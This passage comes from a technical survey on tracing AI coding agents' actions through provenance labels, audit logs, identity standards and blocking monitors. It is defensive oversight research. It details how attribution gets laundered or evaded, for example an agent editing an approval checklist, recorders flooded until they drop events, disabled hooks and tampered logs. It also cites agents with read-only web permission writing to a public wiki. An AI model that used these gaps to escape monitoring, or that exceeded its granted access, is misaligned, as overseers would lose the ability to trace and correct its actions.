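Most services today would discard an unfamiliar label, so the tracker has to keep as much of the link as it can on the user's side. Before the request leaves, the tracker can log the label, the time, a hash of the request and the trace identifier. Many storage services also return an identifier for each stored version of a file, and the tracker can save that identifier with the session's tag. If the user's machine later downloads the same version, the tracker can restore the label.

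Replies need a rule as well. The cautious choice is to give an unlabelled reply the label of the request:

L(reply) := L(request)

The upload tool's confirmation message would get {u, a, b}, which is reasonable. But if the tool had asked for a list of everyone's files, the whole list would get the agent's tag, although the agent influenced only the request. A tracker that only records can instead log a link between the request and the reply and leave the reply's label unchanged, as AgentLoupe does with old prompts. Neither rule helps when a colleague downloads the report to a machine that doesn't exchange records with the user's machine.

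A service may also accept a label and then fail to keep it. The user can ask for a signed receipt that includes the label. If the label is later lost, the receipt shows that the service received it and is responsible for the loss. A receipt can't undo a leak of secret data, so the sender should withhold such data unless it trusts the receiver to enforce the label.

### Standards for agent identity in 2026

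NIST began collecting views on the problem in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The aim is to trace an action to the agent's own identity and then to the person who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a demonstration project, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In its August post, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. NIST expects this to be harder for consumers than for companies, because a service has little control over the agents its customers bring.

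The IETF's most advanced work on agent identity builds on existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies OAuth and WIMSE, a set of standards for identifying running software, without defining a new protocol. Employees of companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta wrote the draft. The IETF's WIMSE working group has adopted it and is developing it, but has not approved it as a standard. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common form for the "act" claim across several types of token, because services now have no consistent way to read it.

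Work on audit records is at an earlier stage. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing logs capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what or what the user intended. The history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) shows that the IETF declined a first request for a meeting on the subject in July. A session took place at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November, where Flanagan also heard participants discuss whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The difference matters for tracing the deletion because the name of the coding agent's software would match thousands of users' sessions, while an identifier for the running copy could lead to the session that wrote `report.sh`.

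None of these drafts helps if the upload tool signs in with an API key from a settings file. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the audit proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which one hop uses browser cookies or API keys. These credentials have no field for an earlier actor. One practical fix is to put a small gateway in front of the service. The gateway would accept only requests with a signed delegation record, store that record with a hash of the outgoing request, and then add the API key itself. The service would still identify the caller only by the key, but the user's organisation would have a record of which agent's work had used it.

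## How provenance is lost or laundered

When a gateway adds an API key to the upload tool's request, the agent is missing from the storage service's log, although the request still takes effect. This is a mild case of laundering, which is any step after which an effect persists but its label or recorded origin is gone or false. Laundering doesn't have to be intentional. A reviewer can check a record for seven kinds of failure:

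| Failure | Link that breaks | Sign | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwatched channel | Tagged process to receiver | A pipe with only one recorded end | Add a probe or close the channel | Channels nobody thought of |
| Covert channel | Agent to a program that shares its hardware | Usually none | Separate the hardware | Whatever the programs still share |
| Intermediary | Request to action | A service account acts for no recorded caller | Send the caller's authority with the request | The reason for the request |
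| Careless tag removal | Input's tag to output | A tag disappears without a removal entry | Keep the decision outside the agent's influence | The reviewer's own mistakes |
| Overloaded recorder | Any link during a busy period | Missing event numbers | Reserve capacity or pause the work | Vague labels for the gap |
| Tampering | Event to stored record | Two records disagree | Keep evidence out of the agent's reach | Entries that were false from the start |
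| False attribution | None, because the recorded link is false | A tag without a path from the agent | Let only the monitor add tags | Files that a program read but did not use |

The first row includes marks lost before a scheduled job runs, implicit flows, and unlabelled summaries, while the last row includes forged delegation links.

### Channels the tracker does not watch

A recorder can miss data flowing through a channel it is supposed to cover, such as a pipe, which carries data from one process to another. In *Minding the Gap* (2026), Kimm, Mishra and Sekar examined Linux records from a test programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The records contained about 2.56 million pipes with no recorded reads or writes, and another 87,313 with only reads or only writes, which suggests that arrows are missing from the provenance graph. The recording software had identified pipes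 by file descriptors, the numbers a process uses for its open files. Programs often duplicate and renumber these, so the two ends of a pipe could get different names. Their own system, Improv, takes each pipe's identifier from the kernel's record of it, which renumbering doesn't affect.

A designer can extend the tracker to cover an unwatched channel or close the channel. Cui and colleagues plan to extend their monitor to the channels it misses. Existing programs keep working under this approach, but each channel needs its own probe and its own rule for passing on marks, and no test can show that the list of channels is complete.

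Kim and colleagues chose to close channels, so FlowSh's sandbox can exchange data with the outside only through monitored files and a network proxy. Because the sandbox blocks other routes by default, it can also stop some that its designers never considered. However, closing channels also makes some legitimate work fail. On a benchmark of shell tasks, 21 of 267 runs failed because they needed a background process, such as a server, to keep running after its command finished. It makes sense to close the channels a task doesn't need and extend the tracker to cover the rest. The weekly report, for example, needs pipes but not shared memory.

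Some channels carry more information than they appear to. FlowSh treats every web request as an output, even one that only fetches a page, because the requested address can contain data. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents with permission only to read the web wrote to a public wiki. FlowSh also labels file names separately from file contents, because a file's existence can reveal information even if a program never opens the file.

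### Covert channels

In 1973, Butler Lampson distinguished legitimate channels, such as files and network messages, from covert ones. In lecture slides on information flow, Stephen Chong lists execution time, power consumption and resource exhaustion among the covert channels.

An agent can accidentally affect another program without passing it any data. Suppose the agent starts a long compilation that slows the machine, so the user's backup reaches a folder an hour late, after another job has deleted a file from it. The backup is incomplete because of the agent, but the record would show only that the compilation and the backup ran at the same time, as countless unrelated programs do.

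Extending the tracker to pass tags through processor load wouldn't help much, because every program on the machine shares the processor and the tracker would soon tag everything. Cui and colleagues, whose monitor can't detect signals sent through timing, suggest looking for unusual use of timing calls. That might reveal a deliberate signal but not the late backup. Running the agent on a separate machine, or giving it a fixed share of the processor and disk, reduces both kinds of influence.

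### The limits of watching a single run

Even a tracker that covered every channel would make mistakes. The standard for a perfect one comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. Under their definition of noninterference, one group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second group sees. Let w be a sequence of commands, each paired with the user who gave it, and let P(w) be the same sequence without group G's commands. G does not interfere with user v if, for every possible sequence w,

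view(v, w) = view(v, P(w))

where view(v, w) is what v sees after the commands in w. For attribution, G is the agent and v is the storage service. If removing the agent's commands could change what the service receives, the agent interferes with it. The difficulty for a tracker is the phrase "every possible sequence", because a log contains only the one that happened.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that watches a program's steps and stops it before it breaks a rule cannot exactly enforce a rule against information flow, because whether information flows from x to y depends partly on the values y would take in other runs. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as one that forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. That rule keeps the program from sending out the file's contents, but it also blocks harmless messages. Similarly,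 a tracker that tags everything a process sends after reading the agent's file will tag any message that carries the file's contents, but it will also tag messages that have nothing to do with the file.

A tracker can try to be more exact by following individual values and branches, but then it may miss real influence. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (2010), give an example that works like this when `agent` is a tagged value of 0 or 1:

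```
delete = 1
temp = 0
if agent == 1:
    temp = 1
if temp != 1:
    delete = 0
```

Suppose the monitor tags any value that the program assigns inside a branch with a tagged condition.

- **If `agent` is 1,** `temp` becomes 1 and gets the tag. The program then skips the last line, so `delete` keeps its untagged 1.
- **If `agent` is 0,** `temp` keeps its untagged 0. The second condition is therefore untagged, and `delete` becomes an untagged 0.

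In both runs, `delete` ends up equal to `agent` but has no tag. Russo and Sabelfeld prove that the problem is general when labels can change during a run. A monitor that considers only the instructions a program executes must either leave some of these flows unmarked or mark so much that it rejects some programs that a standard static analysis certifies as safe.

A hybrid monitor recovers the lost precision by also analysing the branches the program skips. *Hybrid Monitors for Concurrent Noninterference* (Askarov, Chong and Mantel, 2015) extends the idea to programs with several threads, using one monitor for each thread and a global one for all of them. A hybrid check is realistic for `report.sh`, because the monitor can read the whole script before it runs, but not for the storage service, whose code the user doesn't have.

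### Intermediaries that act under their own name

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells "a nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write there.

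Hardy argues that this happened because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission, and could not indicate which one it was using. The company added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which here are references that both identify a file and permit its use. (Flume's capabilities are narrower and permit only adding or removing a tag.) The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

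An intermediary can hide the origin of a request even when it isn't confused in Hardy's sense. Suppose the agent asks a container manager, a background service that runs programs in isolated environments, to start the upload tool. The agent may be authorized to ask, but the tool descends from the manager's process and runs under the manager's account. The manager should log the caller's session tag with each request and pass the tag to whatever it starts. If it can't, the designer can block the agent's access to the manager. Kim and colleagues do this by hiding the socket for Docker, a common container manager, from the sandbox.

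Like delegation records, capabilities show authority but not where the idea for a request came from. If an intermediary combines several callers' requests into one action, its log should list all of them.

### Tags removed too freely

A reviewer can test for missing tags if the record contains both labels and arrows. For an output o with inputs i₁ to iₙ, let L be the label of each and let removed(o) be the tags that someone removed through the approved route. Then

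missing(o) = (L(i₁) ∪ … ∪ L(iₙ)) − L(o) − removed(o)

should be empty. If the night job's inputs carry {u, a, b}, the report carries {u, b} and there is no removal entry, the result is {a}. The test can't detect a tag that was missing from the inputs.

Approved removals need a check of their own. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 to limit who can influence them. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (2006), explain it with a program that releases a secret z if a public variable x is true:

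```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who controls x decides whether the program releases anything, and an attacker who controls z decides what it releases. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can affect neither. This requirement is stronger than access control, which would only stop the attacker from calling `declassify` directly.

Suppose a program removes the agent's tag from `report.sh` when a checklist file contains the word "approved". If the agent can edit the checklist, it can decide whether the tag comes off, even though only the user's program has the right to remove it. If the agent can change `report.sh` after the review, the program removes the tag from text that nobody has read.

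The strict version of the rule would never allow the agent's tag to be removed, because anything that carries the tag may already be under the agent's influence. That is stricter than most users would want. Myers and colleagues relax the rule by letting a program endorse certain untrusted data. For attribution, each removal of the tag should require a recorded endorsement that includes the reviewer's name and a hash of the exact version reviewed. A reviewer can still be wrong, but the record shows who made the decision.

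The usual proofs also omit some channels. Myers and colleagues exclude timing, and *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) reports a potential problem in how one common definition of robust declassification handles programs that never finish.

### Overloaded and incomplete recorders

A recorder can lose events when a program produces them faster than the recorder can store them. In a test from *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023), a shell script generated many events in a short time. Linux Audit, the system's standard recorder, dropped nearly all system-call events once the script reached 1% of its top speed. NoDrop, which isolates the resources for recording different programs, dropped none. Without such isolation, one busy program can make the recorder lose events from other programs running at the same time.

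FlowSh instead pauses a command when the event buffer is 75% full and resumes it at 25%. If the monitor still misses an event, FlowSh gives the command the highest possible label, as though it might have read any file. This is safe for protecting secrets, but an attribution tracker with one tag per session would then attribute the command to every session on the machine. Such a tracker should record "origin unknown", with the start and end of the gap.

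Recorders also lose information under normal load. Kimm and colleagues found that eAudit, an eBPF recorder, left 75 of 190 processes unidentified on a machine that was already running, mostly because those processes had started before the recording did. Improv identified all of them by retrieving the missing details from the kernel. If a process has already ended, Improv creates a placeholder that preserves the process's links in the provenance graph but leaves its program unidentified.

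About 3% of the 52,000 events in that test were also out of order, because each processor core delivers its events separately. A child process's first actions can appear in the log before the record of its creation. A tracker that computes labels from the log would then process the child's file writes before giving the child its parent's label, and the files would stay unlabeled. Improv numbers events with a single counter in the kernel and matches each child with its creation record, which corrected the order in every case. Monitors that copy the parent's label to the child inside the kernel at the fork avoid this problem.

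### Tampering with labels and logs

Anyone who can edit the log can remove the agent from it or add the agent to it. A hash chain makes later edits visible by including the previous hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is the hash function. Changing entry 50 changes h₅₀ and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the recorder should send the latest one to another machine at regular intervals. Then only entries added since the last hash was sent can be changed without detection.

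A hash chain preserves false entries along with true ones. Comparing logs from separate recorders can reveal some of the false ones. If the harness's log contains a shell command but the kernel's record has no shell at that time, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. Improv's repairs also depend on a trustworthy kernel, as Kimm and colleagues acknowledge.

### False attribution

When dependence explosion or label creep spreads a tag to most of a machine, the tag rules out almost nothing. Goguen and Meseguer criticised methods that chain together every potential flow for producing many cases that cannot occur.

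Shared devices are a common source of such cases. Linux gives each terminal session a device name, such as `/dev/pts/4`, and reuses it after the session ends. If the agent's shell writes to that device and the user's new terminal later gets the same name, a tracker that relies on names will connect the two sessions. Kimm and colleagues found about 4 billion possible paths through terminal devices and `/dev/null`, which discards whatever programs write to it. They fix this by giving a device's input and output different names, since data written to a terminal doesn't come back when another program reads from it.

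Someone may also want to pass off their own work as the agent's. The DIFC scheme for the weekly report makes this easy because everyone owns a+, the right to add the agent's tag. A tracker that spreads tags automatically can reserve a+ for the monitor. In either design, a reviewer should look for a recorded path from the agent's shell to the tagged file, though this shows only that the agent may have influenced the file.

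### Telling accidents from deliberate acts

Several kinds of damage look the same in the record whether or not anyone intended them:

| What the record shows | Possible accident | Possible deliberate act |
|---|---|---|
| Missing event numbers | A large compilation filled the buffer | Someone flooded the recorder |
| A file without its earlier mark | The kernel discarded the inode from memory | Someone cleared the mark |
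| A hook log that stops | The hook program crashed | Someone disabled the hook |
| A tag with no path from the agent | The recorder missed a link | Someone added the tag to blame the agent |

A reviewer should treat each of these gaps as missing evidence, not as evidence that the agent was uninvolved or that somebody was hiding something. Evidence from outside the damaged part, such as an administrator's command that disabled the hook, can sometimes settle the question. If the recorder may have been overloaded, the reviewer can rerun the same compilation without the agent. If the recorder drops events again, the load is enough to explain the gap, although someone could still have chosen that moment to start a heavy job.

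## Measuring accuracy and overhead

A missing mark is better evidence that the agent was uninvolved if the tracker rarely loses marks. An investigator therefore needs to know a tracker's error rates before relying on its record of the deletion. Testers can measure these rates by running the tracker on tasks whose causes they already know.

### A test with a known answer

For the weekly report, a test could run as follows:

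1. Draw the true graph in advance, from the agent's shell to the deletion. Use recorded model responses, so that every run has the same graph.
2. Check each link by changing what lies at its start. If a different folder name in `report.sh` changes the upload request, the link is real.
3. Add unrelated activity as a control, such as the user's own backup under the same scheduler and a second agent session that writes a similar report.
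4. Compare the tracker's graph with the true one, link by link.
5. Score each whole chain. It counts only if it leads from the deletion to the right session without a break.
6. Repeat the test with a reboot, a renamed file or a heavy load between the afternoon and the night.

Recall and precision summarise step 4. Recall is the share of true links that the tracker recorded, and precision is the share of recorded links that are true. Precision means little without the control, because the tracker then has almost nothing to mark by mistake.

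Cui and colleagues' test of Agent-Warden had no such control. The number of runs also limits what its perfect scores can show. Even if 30 runs were a random sample of ordinary work, 30 successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 10%. Showing at the same confidence level that a tracker misses fewer than 1% of chains takes about 300 runs without a miss.

It also helps if someone other than the developers designs the tasks. In a DARPA programme, an independent team tested TRACE, the recorder that Irshad and colleagues built, five times by attacking the machines it monitored. Irshad and colleagues contrast these one-shot tests with the usual practice, in which developers keep refining a prototype until it reaches the figure they want. TRACE's records contained enough evidence to detect over 80% of the attack stages. But one stage can leave many traces,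 so a recorder may lose many links and still score well on this measure.

### Two invented examples

**Six links.** Suppose a tracker records each of the six links between the agent and the deletion with probability 0.95, and the failures are independent. The chance that it records the whole chain is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735

or about 74%. For the whole chain to survive 95% of the time, the tracker would have to record each link with a probability of 99.1%.

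Link failures often occur together. A full event buffer can lose several neighbouring links at once, which makes complete chains more common than multiplying the recall for each link would predict. An average can also hide a kind of link that always fails. A tracker that records every fork but never connects a job to its table entry could score above 99% over thousands of links and trace no scheduled commands. Testers should therefore count complete chains directly and report recall separately for each kind of link.

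**Rare events.** Suppose a night's log holds 10,000 events, of which 50 are the agent's. The tracker has a recall of 95%, so it marks 47.5 of the agent's events on average. It also wrongly marks 2% of the other 9,950, which is 199 events. The share of marked events that really are the agent's is

47.5 / (47.5 + 199) ≈ 0.19

or about 19%. This tracker classifies 98% of all events correctly, which sounds good, but a tracker that marked nothing would score 99.5%. To raise the share to 90%, it would have to mark no more than about one unrelated event in 1,900.

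Nobody has published the rates that such calculations need for AgentSight (2025) or for AgentLoupe, Agent-Warden or ActPlane (all 2026). Bao and colleagues call for tests of AgentLoupe with known chains and varied workloads. NeuroTaint's precision and recall cannot be used instead, because they concern influence between texts, not between processes and files.

### Dependence explosion

The second example treats false marks as if they were scattered at random. In practice, dependence explosion tends to produce them in bursts.

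Imagine a service that handles 100 requests in turn. Each has one input and one output, and each output depends only on its own input, so there are 100 true links. A cautious tracker cannot tell which input the service used, so it links every input to every later output:

100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050

Only 2% of these links are true. If another long-running program reads the outputs, the false links multiply again.

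In one of Lee and colleagues' case studies, an attacker broke into a machine and edited `.bash_history`, the file that stores a user's past commands. Every new shell reads that file when it starts, so tracing the attack forward through the standard audit log linked it to 348 processes and 512 files, including those from the user's later editing and browsing. The attack had actually affected four processes and one file.

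#### Splitting a process into units

BEEP (2013) produced that smaller graph by splitting each program's run into units. In the 100-request service, each request would be one unit, leaving only the 100 true links. For 100 files chosen at random from a day's use, BEEP's graphs were on average 13.5 times smaller than those from the audit log. A smaller graph is an improvement only if it keeps the true links, which this comparison didn't check. The case studies are better evidence because Lee and colleagues staged the attacks and knew what the graphs should contain.

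BEEP needs training runs for each program, which are 10 to 200 times slower than normal runs, and must insert logging code into the compiled program. It can miss a real link between units if training never exercises the path by which one hands work to the other. Lee and colleagues consider this unlikely because such paths are basic to how a program works. *MPI* (2017) calls complete training "highly challenging" and instead uses annotations in the program to mark where each task begins and ends. TRACE finds links between units by analyzing the data structures that threads share, instead of using training runs.

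#### Alternating logging with tainting

ProTracer, from 2016, keeps BEEP's units but writes far fewer of their events to disk. When a unit reads a file or receives data, ProTracer only adds a taint to the unit. When the unit changes a file or sends something out, ProTracer writes a log entry that includes the accumulated taints. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user clicks a link to a PDF, opens it in a reader and saves it, which produces 15 events but leaves only two log entries.

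Over a day of emulated use by five kinds of user, ProTracer's logs averaged 13 MB, or 1.28% of the size of BEEP's. In five staged attacks, both systems identified the same sources and processes, but ProTracer's graphs were smaller. For a phishing attack, its graph had 305 points, compared with 864 in BEEP's.

ProTracer requires a kernel module and programs that already contain BEEP's logging code. It also keeps no record of work that has no lasting effect, such as an upload that fails before the server writes anything. An investigator could therefore learn what the agent's script changed, but not everything it tried to do.

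#### Keeping versions

CamFlow (2017) adds a new version of a process or file to its graph whenever information flows into it, which prevents false links from later events to earlier ones. For example, a file-sharing service might send out a document at noon and read `report.sh` at three. If the graph had a single node for the service, a search back from the document could reach the script, even though the service had not yet read it when it sent the document. With versioning, the document depends on the noon version of the service, and the script is linked only to later versions.

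In the 100-request service, a graph without versions or times would allow all 10,000 pairings of input and output. Versions remove the 4,950 in which the output came before the input, leaving the same 5,050 links as before. They show the order of events but do not prevent dependence explosion, so a tracker for long-running services also needs units.

Pasquier and colleagues also let users limit what CamFlow captures to the events a particular analysis needs. How much this reduces overhead depends on the analysis. Installing CamFlow is a bigger change to the machine than loading an eBPF program, because users have to boot the CamFlow project's own kernel.

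### Records with missing events

Units and versions can remove false links but cannot restore events the recorder never captured. Kimm and colleagues looked for such gaps in TRACE's dataset from the last DARPA engagement, a dataset they consider the most complete of the programme's releases. Besides the disconnected pipes, they found 158,850 files and about 11,600 processes that the data did not identify. Over three-quarters of the recorded files had no associated reads, writes or other operations.

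The same data also contains wrong links. The roughly 4 billion false paths through terminals and `/dev/null` are a tiny part of a graph with trillions of paths, but an investigator is likely to encounter them because nearly every process uses these devices. The count of missing links is a minimum because it can't include pipes that the recorder missed entirely, only those with one recorded end.

Improv can repair many of these gaps. In tests on a file search, a web server and a database, eAudit, the recorder Improv builds on, left 61% to 64% of processes unidentified, while Improv left none. The repairs raised the recorder's processor time from 3.1% to 5.5% of the time the test programs used. The programs took 16.6% longer to run with eAudit than with no recorder, and 17.4% longer with Improv.

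#### Losing events under load

Sekar, Kimm and Aich (*eAudit*, 2024) tested recorders on two programs whose system calls they could count in advance. One simulates a mail server, and the other is a shell script that repeatedly starts the small program `echo`, much as `report.sh` starts `cut` and `sort`. On the mail test at full speed, CamFlow lost about 66% of the file creations and deletions, and ProvBPF, another research recorder, lost about 98%.

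The researchers then added pauses to the programs until the recorders could keep up. Sysdig, a widely used monitoring tool, captured everything once the programs ran about three times slower. CamFlow's logging process stayed at full load until the script ran eight times slower and the mail test sixteen times slower. Linux Audit needed no added pauses because it already made the script run about five times slower and the mail test about eight times slower.

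Lost events can also make a recorder look fast. When Sekar and colleagues timed the mail test without pauses, CamFlow's slowdown roughly matched the figure its developers had published, but CamFlow was dropping most of the events. An overhead figure is therefore hard to interpret without the share of events lost.

Sekar and colleagues were comparing rivals with their own system. They ran CamFlow and ProvBPF inside a virtual machine on a two-core processor, so the exact percentages may well differ on a server. However, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues independently found evidence of the general problem. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (2023), they reported that recently proposed audit systems failed to log the vast majority of attack events. On Sekar and colleagues' two programs, eAudit used 4.5% as much processor time as the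 programs did, and it lost no data even at loads where the best earlier recorders lost over 90%.

### Comparing overheads

Sekar and colleagues measured Linux Audit and CamFlow, and Bao and colleagues measured AgentSight. The other figures in the table come from each system's own developers.

| Type | Tracker | Workload and machine | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Linux Audit | Mail-server simulation; 2-core Intel i7-6500U, 8 GB | Recorder uses 6.5 times the program's processor time |
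| Whole system | CamFlow | The same with added pauses, in a virtual machine | Recorder uses 3.6 times the program's processor time |
| Whole system | eAudit | File search, web server, database; 12-core Intel i7-12700, 64 GB | 16.6% longer |
| Whole system | Improv | The same | 17.4% longer |
| Whole system | ProTracer | Web and FTP servers; 4 cores, 4 GB | Under 7% longer |
| Agent | AgentSight | Three Claude Code tasks; 4-core Intel Xeon, 8 GB | 1.7–4.5% longer |
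| Agent | AgentLoupe | The same | 4.5–8.0% longer |
| Agent | Agent-Warden | 1,000 cycles of process and file operations; 16-core AMD 9950X and 8-core Phytium | 0.2–1.1% longer on AMD, 3.5% on Phytium |
| Agent | ActPlane, 32 rules | Replayed agent tool calls and a Linux kernel build; 24-core Intel Core Ultra 9, 125 GB | 1.9% longer for the replay, 6.5% for the build |
| Agent | FlowSh | Single shell calls | 412–982 ms, against 61–78 ms in a permissive sandbox |
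| Byte level | Dytan | Compressing a file with `gzip` | About 30 times as long, or 50 with branches |
| Byte level | libdft | Common command-line tools | 1.14 to 6.03 times as long |
| Byte level | TaintDroid | Processor-heavy test on an Android phone | 14% longer, or 32% in the later version |

The low percentages for agent trackers do not show that they are more efficient than eAudit. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, and a recorder costs almost nothing while the computer waits. If a fraction f of the running time is local work, and the recorder slows that work by s, the whole task slows by

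f × s

Suppose a recorder slows local work by 20%. A software build is all local work, so it takes 20% longer. An agent task with ten seconds of waiting and one second of local work takes 11.2 seconds instead of 11, an increase of 1.8%. Zheng and colleagues explain the difference between ActPlane's two figures this way.

Waiting for the model also makes the measurements less reliable. AgentLoupe added 8.0 seconds to a code-writing task but only 1.8 seconds to a compilation, although a recorder has more to do per second during compilation. Much of the difference may come from the model, because its response times and the number of calls to it vary between runs. Replaying saved model responses with fixed delays would remove this variation.

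The baselines also differ. BEEP's overhead of under 1.4% covers only its own additions to the Linux Audit system, and Ma and colleagues measured slowdowns of up to 43% from Linux Audit alone. Processor time and running time can differ too, as in the Improv test, because a program has to wait while the kernel records each call. To choose between trackers, a buyer would have to run them on the same machine with the same work, and measure both the time taken and the number of events lost. A software build and a shell script that starts many short programs would be demanding tests.

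### Storage, delay and analysts' time

In three minutes of the mail-server test, sysdig produced 9 GB of log, Linux Audit 26 GB and CamFlow 41 GB. Sekar and colleagues estimate that even sysdig would produce over 400 GB a day on each machine at a tenth of its rate in the test. Ordinary use produces much less. In Lee and colleagues' test, one person's computer generated about 700 MB in a day, including 101 MB of BEEP's own entries.

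Storage matters for agents because logs, like AgentLoupe's labels, must outlast the longest interval in the scheduler's tables. Over three months on an emulated server, BEEP's log grew to about 150 GB and ProTracer's to 0.84 GB. At ProTracer's rate, storing several years of logs would be easy.

A recorder also takes time to save an event. When Sekar and colleagues stopped the test programs at random moments, CamFlow still had an average of 280,000 to 435,000 unsaved records in memory, and Linux Audit had 79,000 to 88,000. These backlogs cover up to about a second of activity, which a crash could erase just when the record is most needed. eAudit reduced the backlog about a hundredfold.

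Searching the record also takes time. On logs covering one to five hours, queries took 17 to 74 seconds with BEEP and 3 to 11 seconds with ProTracer. Either is fast enough for an investigator working the next morning.

The analyst's time is probably the larger overhead. In the invented log of 10,000 events, dismissing the 199 false marks at two minutes each would take an analyst more than six and a half hours. Kimm and colleagues warn that analysts faced with too many false paths may give up, or wrongly conclude that no attack took place. Developers usually report the size of the graph as a stand-in for this effort. It would be more direct to give analysts the tracker's graph of a staged deletion, time how long they take to name the responsible session, and count how often they name the wrong one.

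## Using labels to monitor and stop actions

A false mark in a log costs an analyst a few minutes. If a monitor also uses the marks to stop actions, the same mistake can keep the weekly report from going out. When the upload tool, labelled {u, a, b}, is about to send its request to the storage service, a monitor can respond in five ways:

| Response | What happens to the request | Cost if the mark is false |
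|---|---|---|
| Record | It goes out, and the monitor logs its label | An analyst follows a false lead |
| Warn | It goes out, and the user or the agent gets a message | People learn to ignore the messages |
| Hold for approval | It waits for a person to decide | The report is late, and the user has another prompt to read |
| Block | The tool gets an error and keeps running | The report never arrives |
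| Terminate | The monitor ends the process | A legitimate job stops halfway and may leave damaged files |

If the mark is missing, the request goes out under all five responses. Under-tainting can still do more harm with the stricter ones, because a user who expects the monitor to catch dangerous requests may give the agent wider access or stop reading the log.

The session's tag *a* is suitable for recording actions but not for blocking them, because after a few weeks much of the user's work carries it. A blocking rule needs a narrower condition, such as private data being about to leave the machine on the instructions of an untrusted web page. ActPlane's explanations often led agents to change course, but when a scheduled job runs at two in the morning, there is no agent to read a warning and no user awake to approve a request.

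### The burden of approval

Most coding agents rely on users to approve their actions, and there is good evidence that users don't give each request much attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Kim and colleagues say Anthropic has reported that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate.

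Part of the problem is that prompts show users too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. A user who sees `bash report.sh` can't tell what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts user review as a factor in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on files.

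Labels could reduce the number of prompts and give the user something more useful to read. The evidence for the first benefit is much stronger.

### How FlowSh holds back effects

FlowSh, the shell that Kim and colleagues presented in November 2026, runs a command before deciding whether to allow its effects. It treats network requests differently from file changes, which can wait, because a request can't be taken back once a server has received it.

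1. The harness passes FlowSh a command and the label of the agent's context.
2. FlowSh runs the command in a sandbox and raises the command's label with each file it opens and each server it contacts.
3. Before a network request leaves, a proxy outside the sandbox checks whether data with the current label may go to that server. If not, the program gets an error, and the agent can ask the user to approve the same flow in a later command.
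4. File changes go into a separate layer on top of the real files. When the command ends, FlowSh checks its final label against every changed file.
5. If all the changes are allowed, FlowSh applies them and stores the label in the files' attributes. Otherwise it asks the user to approve or reject them all together, since applying only some could leave the files inconsistent.

The label of a command c is

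L(c) = L_ctx ⊔ L_arg ⊔ L(f₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(fₘ) ⊔ L(e₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(eₙ)

where L_ctx is the label of the agent's context, f₁ to fₘ are the files the command opened, and e₁ to eₙ are the servers it contacted. L_arg applies only if the agent passed in variables whose contents it had not read, as in FIDES.

In the tests, each label showed whether the data was trusted and who was allowed to read it. A join is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result.

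Suppose the agent installs the upload tool with `curl https://tools.example/install.sh | bash`, which downloads a script and runs it immediately. The agent has so far read only trusted, public text, and the user has labelled the system's own programs trusted and public. `sales.csv` is trusted but private.

| Event | Label of the command | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The command starts | Trusted, public | None |
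| `curl` downloads the script | Untrusted, public | The proxy allows the request |
| The script writes `upload.conf` in the project folder | Untrusted, public | FlowSh holds the new file |
| The script reads `sales.csv` | Untrusted, private | None |
| The script contacts its own website again | Untrusted, private | The proxy blocks the request |
| The script adds a line to `.bashrc` | Untrusted, private | FlowSh holds the change |
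| The command ends | Untrusted, private | FlowSh asks the user, because only trusted commands may change `.bashrc` |

If the user rejects the change to `.bashrc`, they also lose `upload.conf`. If they accept it, `upload.conf` is also labelled private, even though the script wrote it before opening the sales figures. This over-tainting follows from FlowSh's design, which ignores the order of reads and writes within a command.

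FlowSh accepts any labels that have a join and a highest value. A harness could therefore add the session's tag *a* to L_ctx, and every file the command changed would carry that tag.

### What FlowSh achieved

Kim and colleagues tested FlowSh on 17 knowledge tasks, such as planning a week from messages and a calendar, and on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. They ran each task three times with GPT-6.2 Sol and compared FlowSh with three sandboxes and a simpler labelling scheme that treats the output of every shell command as untrusted and private.

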